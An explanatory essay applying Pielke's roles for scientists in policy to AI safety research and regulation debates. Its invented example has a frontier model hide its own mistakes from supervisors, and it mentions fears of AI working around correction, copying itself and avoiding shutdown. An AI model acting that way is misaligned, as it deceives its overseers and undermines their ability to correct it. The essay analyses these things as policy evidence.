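# Honest brokers and issue advocates among AI safety researchers

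## Four roles for scientists in policy, and who does what in AI safety

In the study of science policy, an honest broker is an expert or group of experts that widens or clarifies the range of policy options and leaves the choice to decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for one policy or a narrow set of policies. The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. drew this contrast in *The Honest Broker* (2007), where he also described two less engaged roles, the pure scientist and the science arbiter. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face a choice between these roles. Many test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and many also have firm opinions about what governments should do with the results.

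### The visitor looking for dinner

Pielke introduces the four roles with one story in the book's first chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics* (online 2012). A visitor to a town wants somewhere to eat, and a local who knows the town can help in four ways.

A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no part in their use in policy. The local in this role has no interest in the visitor's decision and hands over *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, the US government's report on healthy eating. The report is sound and somewhat relevant, but it doesn't tell the visitor where to eat. Pielke doubts that many pure scientists exist. In a later blog post, *Five Modes of Science Engagement* (2015), he concedes that a beginning graduate student might briefly be one, before grant applications bring expectations of impact.

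A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions without telling them what to prefer. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, retold the analogy in her review for American Scientist (2008), where this local is like a hotel concierge, ready for whatever the visitor wants to know. In Pielke's version from a talk in Maine, reported by Groening (2015) in *Untangling the collision of science and politics*, the arbiter suggests three or four restaurants that serve lobster on the water. *The Dutch see Red*, a study of Dutch scientific advisers during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes an arbiter, who may narrow the choice by criteria the decision-maker has set, from an advocate, who narrows it by his or her own values. By that distinction, the list of restaurants is not advocacy if the visitor asked for lobster with a view.

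The issue advocate steers the visitor to one restaurant. Pielke defines the role by "a desire to reduce the scope of available choice", often to a single outcome. An advocate may have an ulterior motive, but doesn't need one. In the Maine version, the local recommended McDonald's, and Pielke wondered whether the local owned stock in the company or had a nephew who worked there. A local who sends every visitor to a favourite restaurant because the food is good is also an advocate.

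The honest broker gives the visitor a list of restaurants, perhaps sorted by location and cuisine. In The Green Pages' review of *The Honest Broker* (2010), the broker also lists the strengths and weaknesses of each. Pielke's usual modern example is a travel website such as Expedia. In the newsletter essay *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he writes that it shows people what they could do and leaves aside what they should do. Unlike an arbiter, who waits for questions, a broker starts from the decision and may bring up a course of action that nobody had considered. Pielke admits that the word "honest" has caused some confusion. He uses it to mean a commitment to clarifying the options, and an arbiter or an open advocate can be just as truthful.

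### The two questions behind the roles

Pielke derives the four roles from two questions on which experts differ, often without noticing. One concerns democracy. In the first answer, which he names after James Madison, democracy is a contest among interest groups, and experts enter it on the same terms as everyone else, by lending their knowledge to a side. The other answer comes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued that nobody knows enough to run a government and that even experts are ignorant about nearly everything outside their subject. Pielke's *The Dilemmas of Democracy* (2025) quotes his conclusion that democracy is "a form of collaboration of ignorant people and experts". The public can choose among alternatives, but somebody has to work out what the alternatives are. *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies* (Grundmann, 2016) cites a passage in which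 Pielke compares this to a car repair, where the mechanic lists the options and the driver chooses.

Pielke's other question is how science serves policy. On the linear model, knowledge comes first and action follows from it. *Devaluing Science*, Jonathan Adler's review of the book in The New Atlantis (2007), quotes two versions of this model. In the weaker version, people must agree on the facts before they can agree politically, and in the stronger one, the facts compel a particular policy. Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, argues that people assume the linear model whenever they say "follow the science" in an argument over vaccine mandates or a ban on fossil-fuel cars. On the stakeholder model, science for policy is not free of values, and the needs of those who will use the knowledge should influence which knowledge scientists produce. An expert who accepts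 this model therefore has to consider the policy decision as well as the data.

Crossing the two questions gives four combinations:

| | Linear model: facts settle policy | Stakeholder model: facts and users' aims both count |
|---|---|---|
| **Madison: competing interests** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Schattschneider: experts clarify choices** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

A scientist who believes that facts settle policy and that politics is a contest of interests has little to do beyond publishing, since the competing groups will pick up the facts and those facts will settle the matter. One who shares that faith in facts but holds Schattschneider's view of democracy will want decision-makers to have the right facts, and so will be ready to answer their questions. The stakeholder model holds that facts alone cannot settle policy, which changes the scientist's job under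 both views of democracy. An expert who sees politics as a contest and wants to influence policy picks a side. For an expert who thinks the task is to give the public a real choice, it makes sense to lay out the options.

The columns of the table probably matter more than the rows. Grundmann points out that advocates and brokers both deal openly with the alternatives facing a decision-maker, whereas pure scientists and arbiters act as sources of information. In Pielke's scheme, the honest broker is therefore as involved in policy as the advocate, though people often assume that brokers belong with the scientists who stick to the facts.

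According to Jasanoff's review, Pielke complains that scientists become issue advocates because they believe in the linear model, yet the table pairs that model with the pure scientist and the science arbiter. The two statements are compatible because, once the facts seem to point to a policy, a believer in the linear model defends that policy while sincerely claiming only to report facts. Pielke calls this stealth advocacy, meaning arguing for a policy while presenting oneself as a pure scientist or a science arbiter. The term also suits an advocate who poses as an honest broker and rigs the list of options, though Pielke's definition mentions only the first two disguises.

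Stealth advocacy is also the only conduct Pielke tells scientists to avoid. In a passage that David Pannell quotes in *Science and policy*, he writes that all four roles "are critically important and necessary in a functioning democracy", although scientists have to choose among them. He writes in the book's closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), that issue advocates have "a noble role in any democracy". Pielke mixes the roles himself. In the 2015 post he describes himself as a strong advocate of a carbon tax and of reform at FIFA, football's governing body, and says he is also helping a committee of the US National Research Council with arbitration and brokering.

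He does prefer some roles to others, however. The closing chapter warns that advocacy "overwhelmingly threatens the others", especially brokering, and most of his reviewers conclude that he favours the broker. He concedes that a debate can do without brokers when advocacy groups already cover the whole range of options. He also thinks a lone expert can hardly manage arbitration or brokering on a heated subject, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he would give both jobs to committees with good connections to policymakers. He thinks the right role depends on whether people share the goals at stake and how uncertain the outcomes are. Some of his critics doubt that anyone can broker options without favouring some of them.

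Pielke describes the roles as ideal types that real scientists only approximate, and the labels can easily change meaning when researchers try to count the scientists in each role. *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers* surveyed US and German scientists who worked on the COVID-19 pandemic and grouped them by how they saw themselves. It classed 14% as issue advocates and 12% as honest brokers. But its honest brokers kept away from politics and claimed no special authority in policy disputes, which seems much closer to Pielke's pure scientist than to someone who compiles a list of options for a minister. The survey added the label "issue advisors" for a further 29%, who considered themselves detached from politics but thought their expertise should carry weight in policy disputes. Self-descriptions are weak evidence of conduct, so placing a researcher in one of the roles requires looking at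 what the researcher does with a finding.

### AI safety in outline

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems might cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Its researchers concentrate on general-purpose systems, such as those behind chatbots and software agents, and especially on frontier models, the most capable such systems at a given time. One fear is misuse, such as a model helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Another is loss of control. Developers train these systems on vast amounts of data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what a system will aim at in a new situation. A very capable system could pursue an aim that nobody intended and work around the people trying to correct it. In the worst case, humanity would permanently lose control of its future or die out. Some researchers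 worry more about the power that the strongest systems would give to whichever company or government controls them. Estimates of how likely these outcomes are differ enormously, even among specialists.

Several kinds of organisation work on AI safety. University groups publish research on how models behave and why. Developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ large numbers of safety researchers, who can study unreleased models that outsiders rarely see. These companies will also have to follow any new rules. Some governments have set up technical institutes, such as the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom, to test models and advise ministers. Evaluation organisations outside the developers also test what AI systems can do and how they behave. METR, an American non-profit, is one of the best known. Campaign groups such as PauseAI press for particular policies,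 and a few organisations do both research and campaigning. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the work outside companies and governments.

None of these bodies is tied to one role. A professor can campaign, and a company's researchers can answer a regulator's factual questions as arbiters. AI also lacks a single body that can form an expert consensus, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, so regulators hear from everyone separately.

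The same study applied Pielke's two engaged roles, issue advocate and honest broker, to that group. US agencies generally must invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing it. Tran and colleagues gathered 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed regulations and requests for information about AI, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared six types of commenter. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, civil society organisations and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from companies. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues interpret such differences as ways of broadening or narrowing a regulator's choices.

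Citation counts are weak evidence of whether a commenter acted as an honest broker or an issue advocate, since the data don't record which options a comment endorsed, and an advocate can cite as heavily as a broker. Civil society groups, for example, cited every type of source more often than companies did, but the study describes them as drawing on whatever supported their position, as a well-prepared issue advocate would. The figures do give a fair picture of who brings documented evidence to American regulators on AI in general, though catastrophic risk is only part of that subject.

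*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) quotes a call for papers that lists licensing, evaluation, disclosures and monitoring after release as regulatory topics. Four proposals are common in AI safety. Reporting duties would require developers to tell a regulator or the public about their safety tests and about accidents. Audits would have outsiders check whether a developer's claims are accurate and its precautions work. Licensing would require companies to get the state's permission before training or releasing certain models. The most drastic proposal is to slow or pause the development of more capable systems, by agreement among companies, by national law or by treaty. Supporters of the stricter measures tend to think that a serious accident could happen before anyone has proved it possible, while opponents point to the benefits that would be lost and to the firms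 or countries that would continue anyway.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) divides the field in another way, separating process regulations, which help society find and study risks, from substantive ones. It argues that, for now, process regulations matter more than getting every substantive rule right. A reporting duty is a process regulation, and a pause is clearly substantive. Audits and licences could be either, depending on what happens to a developer that fails. The argument is itself a policy recommendation, and a reader who wants a pause this year would reject it.

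### One finding in four roles

In an invented example, a university researcher named Ruth gives a frontier model 200 office tasks. She finds that in 24 of them (12%), the model made a mistake and then hid it from the person supervising the work. Reviewers who read the model's full activity log spotted 21 of the 24 cases, while reviewers who saw only the finished work spotted 5.

As a pure scientist, Ruth publishes the tasks, the logs and the rates, then starts her next experiment. Her paper does not mention regulation. A ministry official or a lobbyist may read it, but she does not follow up with either.

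As a science arbiter, she answers a letter from a parliamentary committee asking whether other companies' models behave the same way and whether an outside auditor could catch this behaviour. She says that she tested one model and cannot speak for the rest, and that auditors would probably catch most cases with the full logs and few without them. When a committee member asks whether audits should then be compulsory, she says that this is for the committee to decide.

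To act as an honest broker, she joins a panel with an economist, a lawyer and an engineer from industry, because Pielke doubts that individuals can fill the role alone. The panel's paper sets out what each policy would do about concealed mistakes, without ranking the options. A reporting duty costs little, but it reveals only what developers choose to look for. Audits work if auditors can read the logs, so companies would have to show confidential material to outsiders. A licensing law would let a regulator refuse a model that conceals too much, though Ruth's study doesn't establish how much is too much. A pause would keep more capable models of this kind off the market while researchers look for a remedy, but it would delay useful products for a period that nobody can estimate. The panel also describes leaving the matter to the companies, and it adds an option the committee had not thought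 of, which is to make developers keep activity logs for two years so that investigators can consult them after an accident.

As an issue advocate, Ruth writes a newspaper article supporting the licensing bill and says in the first paragraph that she wants parliament to pass it. She reports the same 24 cases in 200 as in her paper, and adds her judgement that a concealed mistake in a hospital or a power station is worse than a few months' wait for a new product. A colleague could accept all her numbers, give more weight to the delay and campaign against the bill. If Ruth had left out her preference and written that licensing follows from the data alone, the article would have been stealth advocacy.

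## Whether the dispute over AI risk is about facts or about values

The role that suits an expert depends partly on the issue. In *Values*, the fourth chapter of *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) argues that science plays one part when people share values and uncertainty is low, and a very different part in the opposite circumstances. *Honest Brokers and Concern Trolls* (2009), a blogger's summary of the book, matches the four roles to these circumstances. If people broadly share the goals and experts can predict fairly well what each option would lead to, a pure scientist or a science arbiter can supply facts that can settle the choice. If people disagree about the goals, or nobody can predict the outcomes, facts cannot settle it, and the only roles left for an expert who still wants to help are the issue advocate, who argues for one option, and the honest broker, who lays out several.

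### Tornadoes, abortion and earthquakes

Pielke illustrates the test with a thought experiment, which Jasanoff retells in her review for American Scientist. Fifty people are sitting in an auditorium when somebody shouts that a tornado is approaching, and they have to decide whether to go down to the basement. They all want to live, so they need information about when, where and how hard the tornado will strike. Pielke then asks the reader to imagine the same people deciding whether to allow abortion in their community, where no amount of new knowledge would bring the two sides together.

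Pielke calls these situations tornado politics and abortion politics. *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (Pannell, 2007) reproduces his list of contrasts. In tornado politics, people use information to compare the alternatives and want the analysis to be comprehensive. In abortion politics, they use information to justify a decision they have already made, so they want the analysis to be selective. Pielke considers neither kind better. He thinks problems start when scientists treat an abortion-like issue as a tornado-like one, because people then covertly bring their political preferences into the scientific debate. Pannell's own example of this mistake is climate change.

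Pielke's test has two conditions, shared values and low uncertainty, though the two labels can hide this. Abortion fails on values, but an issue can also fail on uncertainty alone. *earthquake politics tornado politics* (2012) adds earthquakes and climate change to Pielke's pair, as cases where some of the uncertainty is irreducible. Everyone in a city near a fault wants to survive, but no seismologist can tell them when an earthquake will strike, and they still have to decide how much to spend on stronger buildings. In his book's chapter on uncertainty, Pielke warns that research meant to reduce uncertainty often increases it, and that people may go on disagreeing even when it shrinks.

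AI risk looks more like the earthquake than like either of Pielke's examples. Most experts who argue about it want to avoid the same disaster but disagree about whether it is coming. When they discuss what governments should do, however, they also disagree about values.

### How more research can deepen a dispute

Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, thinks science often makes disputes over values worse. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) begins with the US presidential election of 2000, which depended on a certified margin of 537 votes out of almost six million in Florida. Counting votes is a very simple technical problem, but Sarewitz asks what would have happened if the country had given the count to a panel of experts. The panel would have needed statisticians, engineers and psychologists, who would have argued over what makes a ballot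 valid. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* showed that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria. Courts and politicians ended the dispute in 36 days without agreeing on the true count, and the country broadly accepted the result.

Sarewitz's explanation is an "excess of objectivity". Research on a complicated problem produces many sound findings, and nobody can combine them into a complete picture, so everyone has to select. People with different values can therefore build opposing cases from true facts. He thinks this would happen even if every scientist were scrupulous.

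Sarewitz also thinks that a scientist's discipline influences which facts seem important. In 2001, the ecologists David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported that genes from genetically modified corn had spread into native Mexican maize. Researchers who engineered crops attacked the methods and dismissed the paper. An ecologist who studied how genes move between plants admitted the flaws but thought part of the paper was well supported and important. Sarewitz connects this split to what each group studies, since genetic engineers concentrate on the changes they intend, while ecologists look for side effects across a whole system. If he is right, much of the disagreement would remain even without industry money and political bias.

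Both sides of the debate over licensing could also easily quote Ruth's invented study from the previous section accurately. A supporter can cite the 24 tasks in 200 where the model hid its mistake. An opponent can cite the 21 of those 24 that reviewers found in the activity logs, and conclude that ordinary supervision works. A second study with 2,000 tasks would make both numbers more precise, but the two could still disagree about licensing.

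Sarewitz proposes settling the value dispute through politics first and then asking scientists to help reach the agreed goals. He half-seriously suggests a "quiet period" in which anyone who makes a scientific claim in public debate must also state the values and private interests behind it. He admits that the ozone treaty is the most obvious case of science clearing the way for a decision, but points out that researchers had identified a single chemical cause and industry had invented substitutes. AI differs in both respects, because its risks have no single cause and its developers have no substitute to sell.

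Jasanoff raises a different objection, which also applies to Pielke. The line between the two kinds of politics moves as knowledge grows. For example, people once regarded burning large amounts of carbon as a lifestyle choice, but climate science has made it much harder to defend as one. She also doubts that experts facing a value conflict should always widen the choice. In 1984, a British commission proposed allowing state-regulated experiments on embryos only up to 14 days. By narrowing the options, the commission produced a compromise that politicians could accept. Similarly, if tests showed beyond doubt that a certain AI model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, many people who value open access to models would probably accept a restriction on that one, whatever they thought about the rest.

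### The argument from shared goals

Some people who worry about AI consider it a clear case of tornado politics. Their argument has four premises:

1. Practically nobody wants an AI catastrophe.
2. The probability of one is a question of fact.
3. Whether a given policy would reduce that probability is also a question of fact.
4. A policy that reduces it substantially is worth what it costs.

If all four hold, whoever knows the facts can tell governments what to do.

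The claim that nobody wants a catastrophe is hard to dispute. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) describes a May 2023 statement, signed by many of the best-known AI scientists, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who think such fears are overblown don't want extinction either. It is also true that the probability of a catastrophe and the effect of policies are factual questions, although nobody can yet answer them with much confidence.

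Only the premise about cost fails, and it is a value judgement. It seems obvious in Pielke's auditorium example because going down to the basement takes almost no effort. If a place in the basement cost a year's wages, some of the fifty people would pay and others would risk staying upstairs, even though they all wanted to live and had heard the same forecast.

Policies on AI have substantial downsides, and people disagree about how to weigh them. They differ on how much risk is acceptable. One person finds any real chance of extinction intolerable because most of humanity never agreed to take that risk, while another would accept a small chance in return for large gains, as societies do with other technologies. People also value the forgone benefits differently. For example, a two-year delay to a new cancer drug matters more to someone who has the cancer than to a healthy 30-year-old.

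Open access is another source of conflict. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can study and adapt the model, and the developer can't take it back. A researcher who doesn't want to depend on a handful of companies might accept more misuse to keep that freedom. Strict licensing rules could leave the strongest systems with the few firms that can afford to comply, and some people fear that concentration of power more than they fear an accident. American and Chinese officials may each consider the other country's dominance in AI worse than a somewhat higher risk of losing control of the technology.

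Some critics object to the preoccupation with existential risk itself. One prominent critic, Timnit Gebru, questioned in June 2023 how much serious attention such worries deserve, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recounts. Such critics argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation. Their argument is partly a prediction about where politicians' attention would otherwise go and partly a judgement about how much harm to people today should count against possible harm to everyone later.

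### Separating the questions

Most of these disagreements mix facts with values. The disagreement over rivalry with China, for instance, involves a guess about whether China would slow down too and a preference about who should lead. It therefore helps to divide the dispute into smaller questions and classify each one.

| Question | Mainly about | What could help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What can today's models do, and how do they behave? | Facts | Tests and records of accidents |
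| How capable will models be in five years? | Facts, as a forecast | Current trends, and waiting |
| Would a far more capable system escape human control? | Facts, as cause and effect | Experiments on weaker systems, which may not carry over |
| Would a slowdown make a catastrophe less likely? | Facts, as cause and effect | Evidence on how rival companies and countries react |
| What would a delay cost? | Facts for the amounts, values for their weight | Economic and medical estimates |
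| How much risk is acceptable for how much benefit? | Values | Public debate and votes |
| Who should control the strongest systems? | Values, with facts about how each candidate would behave | Public debate and law |
| Who should bear the cost of delay? | Values | Bargaining and compensation |

A science arbiter can work comfortably on the question about today's models. The forecasts and the questions of cause and effect are harder, even though values need not be the obstacle. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, write that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. They give the example of a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that might each have a star. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. An arbiter can honestly report that range, but it isn't much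 help to someone who would bet only on better than even odds.

Experts also disagree about how much evidence to require before acting, and the answer depends partly on values too. Someone who wants proof of danger before restricting a company and someone who wants proof of safety before releasing a model can read the same test results and reach opposite conclusions.

### Three people consider a slowdown

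A simple calculation shows why it matters whether the dispute is about facts or values. Suppose that a slowdown in AI development would avert a catastrophe that everyone counts as a loss of 100 units. Slowing down makes sense to a person if the probability of the catastrophe, multiplied by 100, is greater than the loss they assign to the slowdown itself. Three people, A, B and C, each make this calculation.

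| Person | Risk without a slowdown | Expected loss averted | Cost of slowing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10 | 5 | Slow down |
| B | 1% | 1 | 5 | Carry on |
| C | 10% | 10 | 20 | Carry on |

B and C both oppose the slowdown and might sign the same letter against it. B has the same values as A but thinks the danger is much smaller, and would support the slowdown if new tests convinced B that the risk was above 5%. C agrees with A that the risk is 10%. Suppose C also expects the same delays to the same products as A does, but minds them more. Further proof that the risk is 10% wouldn't change C's position, because C would support the slowdown only if the risk were above 20%, which neither A nor C believes.

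A scientist who thinks every opponent is like B will keep publishing evidence and wonder why it doesn't persuade C. C might respond to a different proposal, and finding one is work for an honest broker. For example, a slowdown that exempted medical research and kept the same protection might reduce C's loss from 20 to 8, which would be enough for C to support it.

The example simplifies by assuming that slowing down removes the whole risk and that everyone values the loss at 100. If other countries carried on and the slowdown removed only 40% of the risk, A would gain 4, lose 5 and side with the opponents. Evidence can change minds here too, but it has to be about foreign governments. Someone who cares greatly about all the generations that would never be born might value the loss at 1,000, and would then want to slow down even at B's 1%.

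### Where experts disagree

The best-known attempt to find out what divides the experts took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American research group, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a sceptical group of two specialists and nine superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and a concerned group of 11 specialists. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds.

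At the start of the study, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

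These sceptics are like B in the slowdown example. If the loss were 100, the concerned group would expect slowing down to avert 20 of it, and the sceptics would expect it to avert 0.12. At a cost of 5, the two groups would choose opposite policies even with identical values. But the project asked people for probabilities, so it could hardly have found people like C. Its sample was also small, and the organisers picked the participants because they disagreed.

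Even so, evidence was unlikely to settle the matter. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes due to be resolved by 2030 would on average close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics did say that demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would move them more than theory would. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

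A larger FRI tournament in 2022 had already produced a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters discussed the threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been resolved, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters did not hold consistently higher or lower views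 of the long-term risk. The specialists' closer forecast on the Olympiad therefore does not show that the worried specialists are also right about 2100.

Newer surveys suggest that opinions about AI's progress respond to events. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI's effects for the second time in nine months, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations. That doesn't mean forecasts are converging on a single answer. An earlier analysis of the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that disagreement between experts made up only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. A minister who listened to only one adviser would still face a wide range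 of possible outcomes.

The broadest evidence that the dispute is mainly factual comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), which used language models to break down what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The study paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the root of each disagreement. On existential risk, 40.1% of the roots concerned cause and effect, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% current facts and only 11.1% what is desirable. In one pair, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable. They differed on whether safety measures could keep up with the technology and whether society could recover from a failure.

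Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people often leave their values unspoken. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer missing premises, which helps but adds another layer of interpretation. A more serious limitation for policy is that guests mostly argued about how dangerous AI is. Values can matter more when people discuss what should be done, as in one of the study's examples from the debate over jobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs, but Dalio wanted governments to treat this as an emergency. Two of the four roots of their disagreement were about values, including whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action, compared with 6.7% of the roots in the jobs debate as a whole.

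Surveys of experts and the public also suggest that beliefs about AI are a poor guide to policy preferences. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. The survey doesn't establish whether learning about AI safety makes people worry or worried people are more likely to study it. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that 56% of experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years. Yet nearly the same share of each group, a little over half, worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much.

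The most developed case against treating AI as an emergency comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They argue that inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to adopt them can each only go so fast, so a sudden jump in what models can do would not produce a sudden jump in AI's effects. They also expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and restricted access to important systems.

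Narayanan and Kapoor present their position as a description of current AI, a prediction, and a recommendation about how to treat AI. Evidence can test the description now and the prediction over the coming years, but the recommendation depends on values as well as evidence. They want governments to make society resilient to harm, and they oppose efforts to keep powerful models in a few hands, partly because this would concentrate power. They therefore resemble B in their estimate of the danger and C in the weight they give to the downsides of restriction. Their worry about concentrated power would remain even if they turned out to be wrong about the speed of change.

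People who disagree this much can still support the same measures. Daniel Kokotajlo and others had published a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with them, and both sides endorsed transparency, auditing and reporting. These measures are undemanding enough to be worthwhile under either side's estimate of the risk, and they would help to show whose estimate is better. A pause has neither advantage, which is probably why it divides people much more sharply.

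### The political dispute over pace in September 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. ANI (September 2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, summarised its proposals as outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. But on 29 September Donald Trump, the US president, vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

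Trump's words fit several positions, so this may not be the clash of values it sounds like. He may think, like B, that the danger is small. He may accept Amodei's view of the danger but give more weight to the harm of delay, as C does. Or he may believe that an American slowdown would achieve little because other countries would carry on. He evidently thinks AI needs some precautions, since on the same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. His view of who should be in charge is clearer. Axios (September 2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* that he had rejected other guardrails earlier in the month.

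Koçak and colleagues fear that disagreements about forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity, and that people would then give evidence less weight. A public quarrel between a president and a technology executive might well have that effect, because supporters of each man may adopt his estimate of the risk along with his politics. For now, an adviser to Trump would do well to find out which objection Trump holds. If Trump puts the risk at 1%, tests on the newest models could change his mind. If he agrees with Amodei about the risk but expects China to race ahead, he would learn more from an assessment of whether China would keep to an agreement.

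## Whether expert advice can be neutral

A science arbiter can leave the policy choice to others only if they can work out what the evidence shows without relying on their own values. An honest broker must do this for every option on a list, and must also decide what goes on the list. Many philosophers of science doubt that anyone can keep values entirely out of either task. Their main argument starts from the risk of error, and it applies directly to tests of AI models.

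### The value-free ideal

On the traditional view, social, ethical and political values should not influence how scientists reason from evidence. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, calls this the value-free ideal and argues against it. The ideal allows values in some decisions. A scientist may study cancer because it kills people, and must refuse to run experiments that would harm the subjects. Society may also decide on moral grounds whether to use a discovery. The ideal excludes values from the work in between, when scientists collect data, classify them and decide what they show.

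Defenders needn't claim that real scientists manage this. In the version Dressel discusses in *Inductive risk*, scientists should avoid significant value judgments "as much as possible". This is attractive for policy because if a toxicologist's dislike of the chemical industry influences her finding that a solvent is dangerous, a minister who bans the solvent on that basis has followed her politics without knowing it.

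In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgments. He thought a common objection to neutrality, that scientists have human biases, was weak because a defender of neutrality can reply that a good scientist tries to get rid of them.

### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner's argument has four premises:

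1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral question.

Rudner concludes that scientists make moral judgments in the course of doing science. He compares testing a drug for a lethal amount of poison with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects, where anyone would want to be much surer about the drug. He also wonders how improbable an uncontrollable chain reaction had to be before the Manhattan Project's scientists would set off the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

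Routine statistics involves the same judgment. Researchers often use a 5% significance level, so when there is no effect, a test will wrongly report an effect about one time in 20. A stricter level produces fewer of these false positives but more false negatives, where the test misses a real effect. The 5% level is a convention, and researchers can't prove mathematically which mistake is worse.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument. She argued that scientists' mistakes can do real damage because people treat their statements as authoritative, and that scientists have the same duty as anyone else to consider damage they can foresee. She also argued that the risk arises well before a researcher accepts or rejects a hypothesis, whenever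 they choose a method or decide how to classify an observation.

Her best example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that Dow Chemical's toxicologists published in 1978. Pathologists have examined the study's slides of rat livers at least three times, in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their review. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless risks leaving the public unprotected, while one who calls them all cancerous risks imposing needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because they could have recognised heavily dosed rats by other signs of poisoning in the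 livers.

Douglas argues that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands but must never count as evidence themselves. A pathologist who especially fears missing a cancer may count borderline growths as tumours, but she may not count healthy tissue as a tumour because she wants dioxin banned. The distinction is sound, but outsiders will struggle to enforce it because they see only how many tumours she reports.

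### A verdict on an AI model

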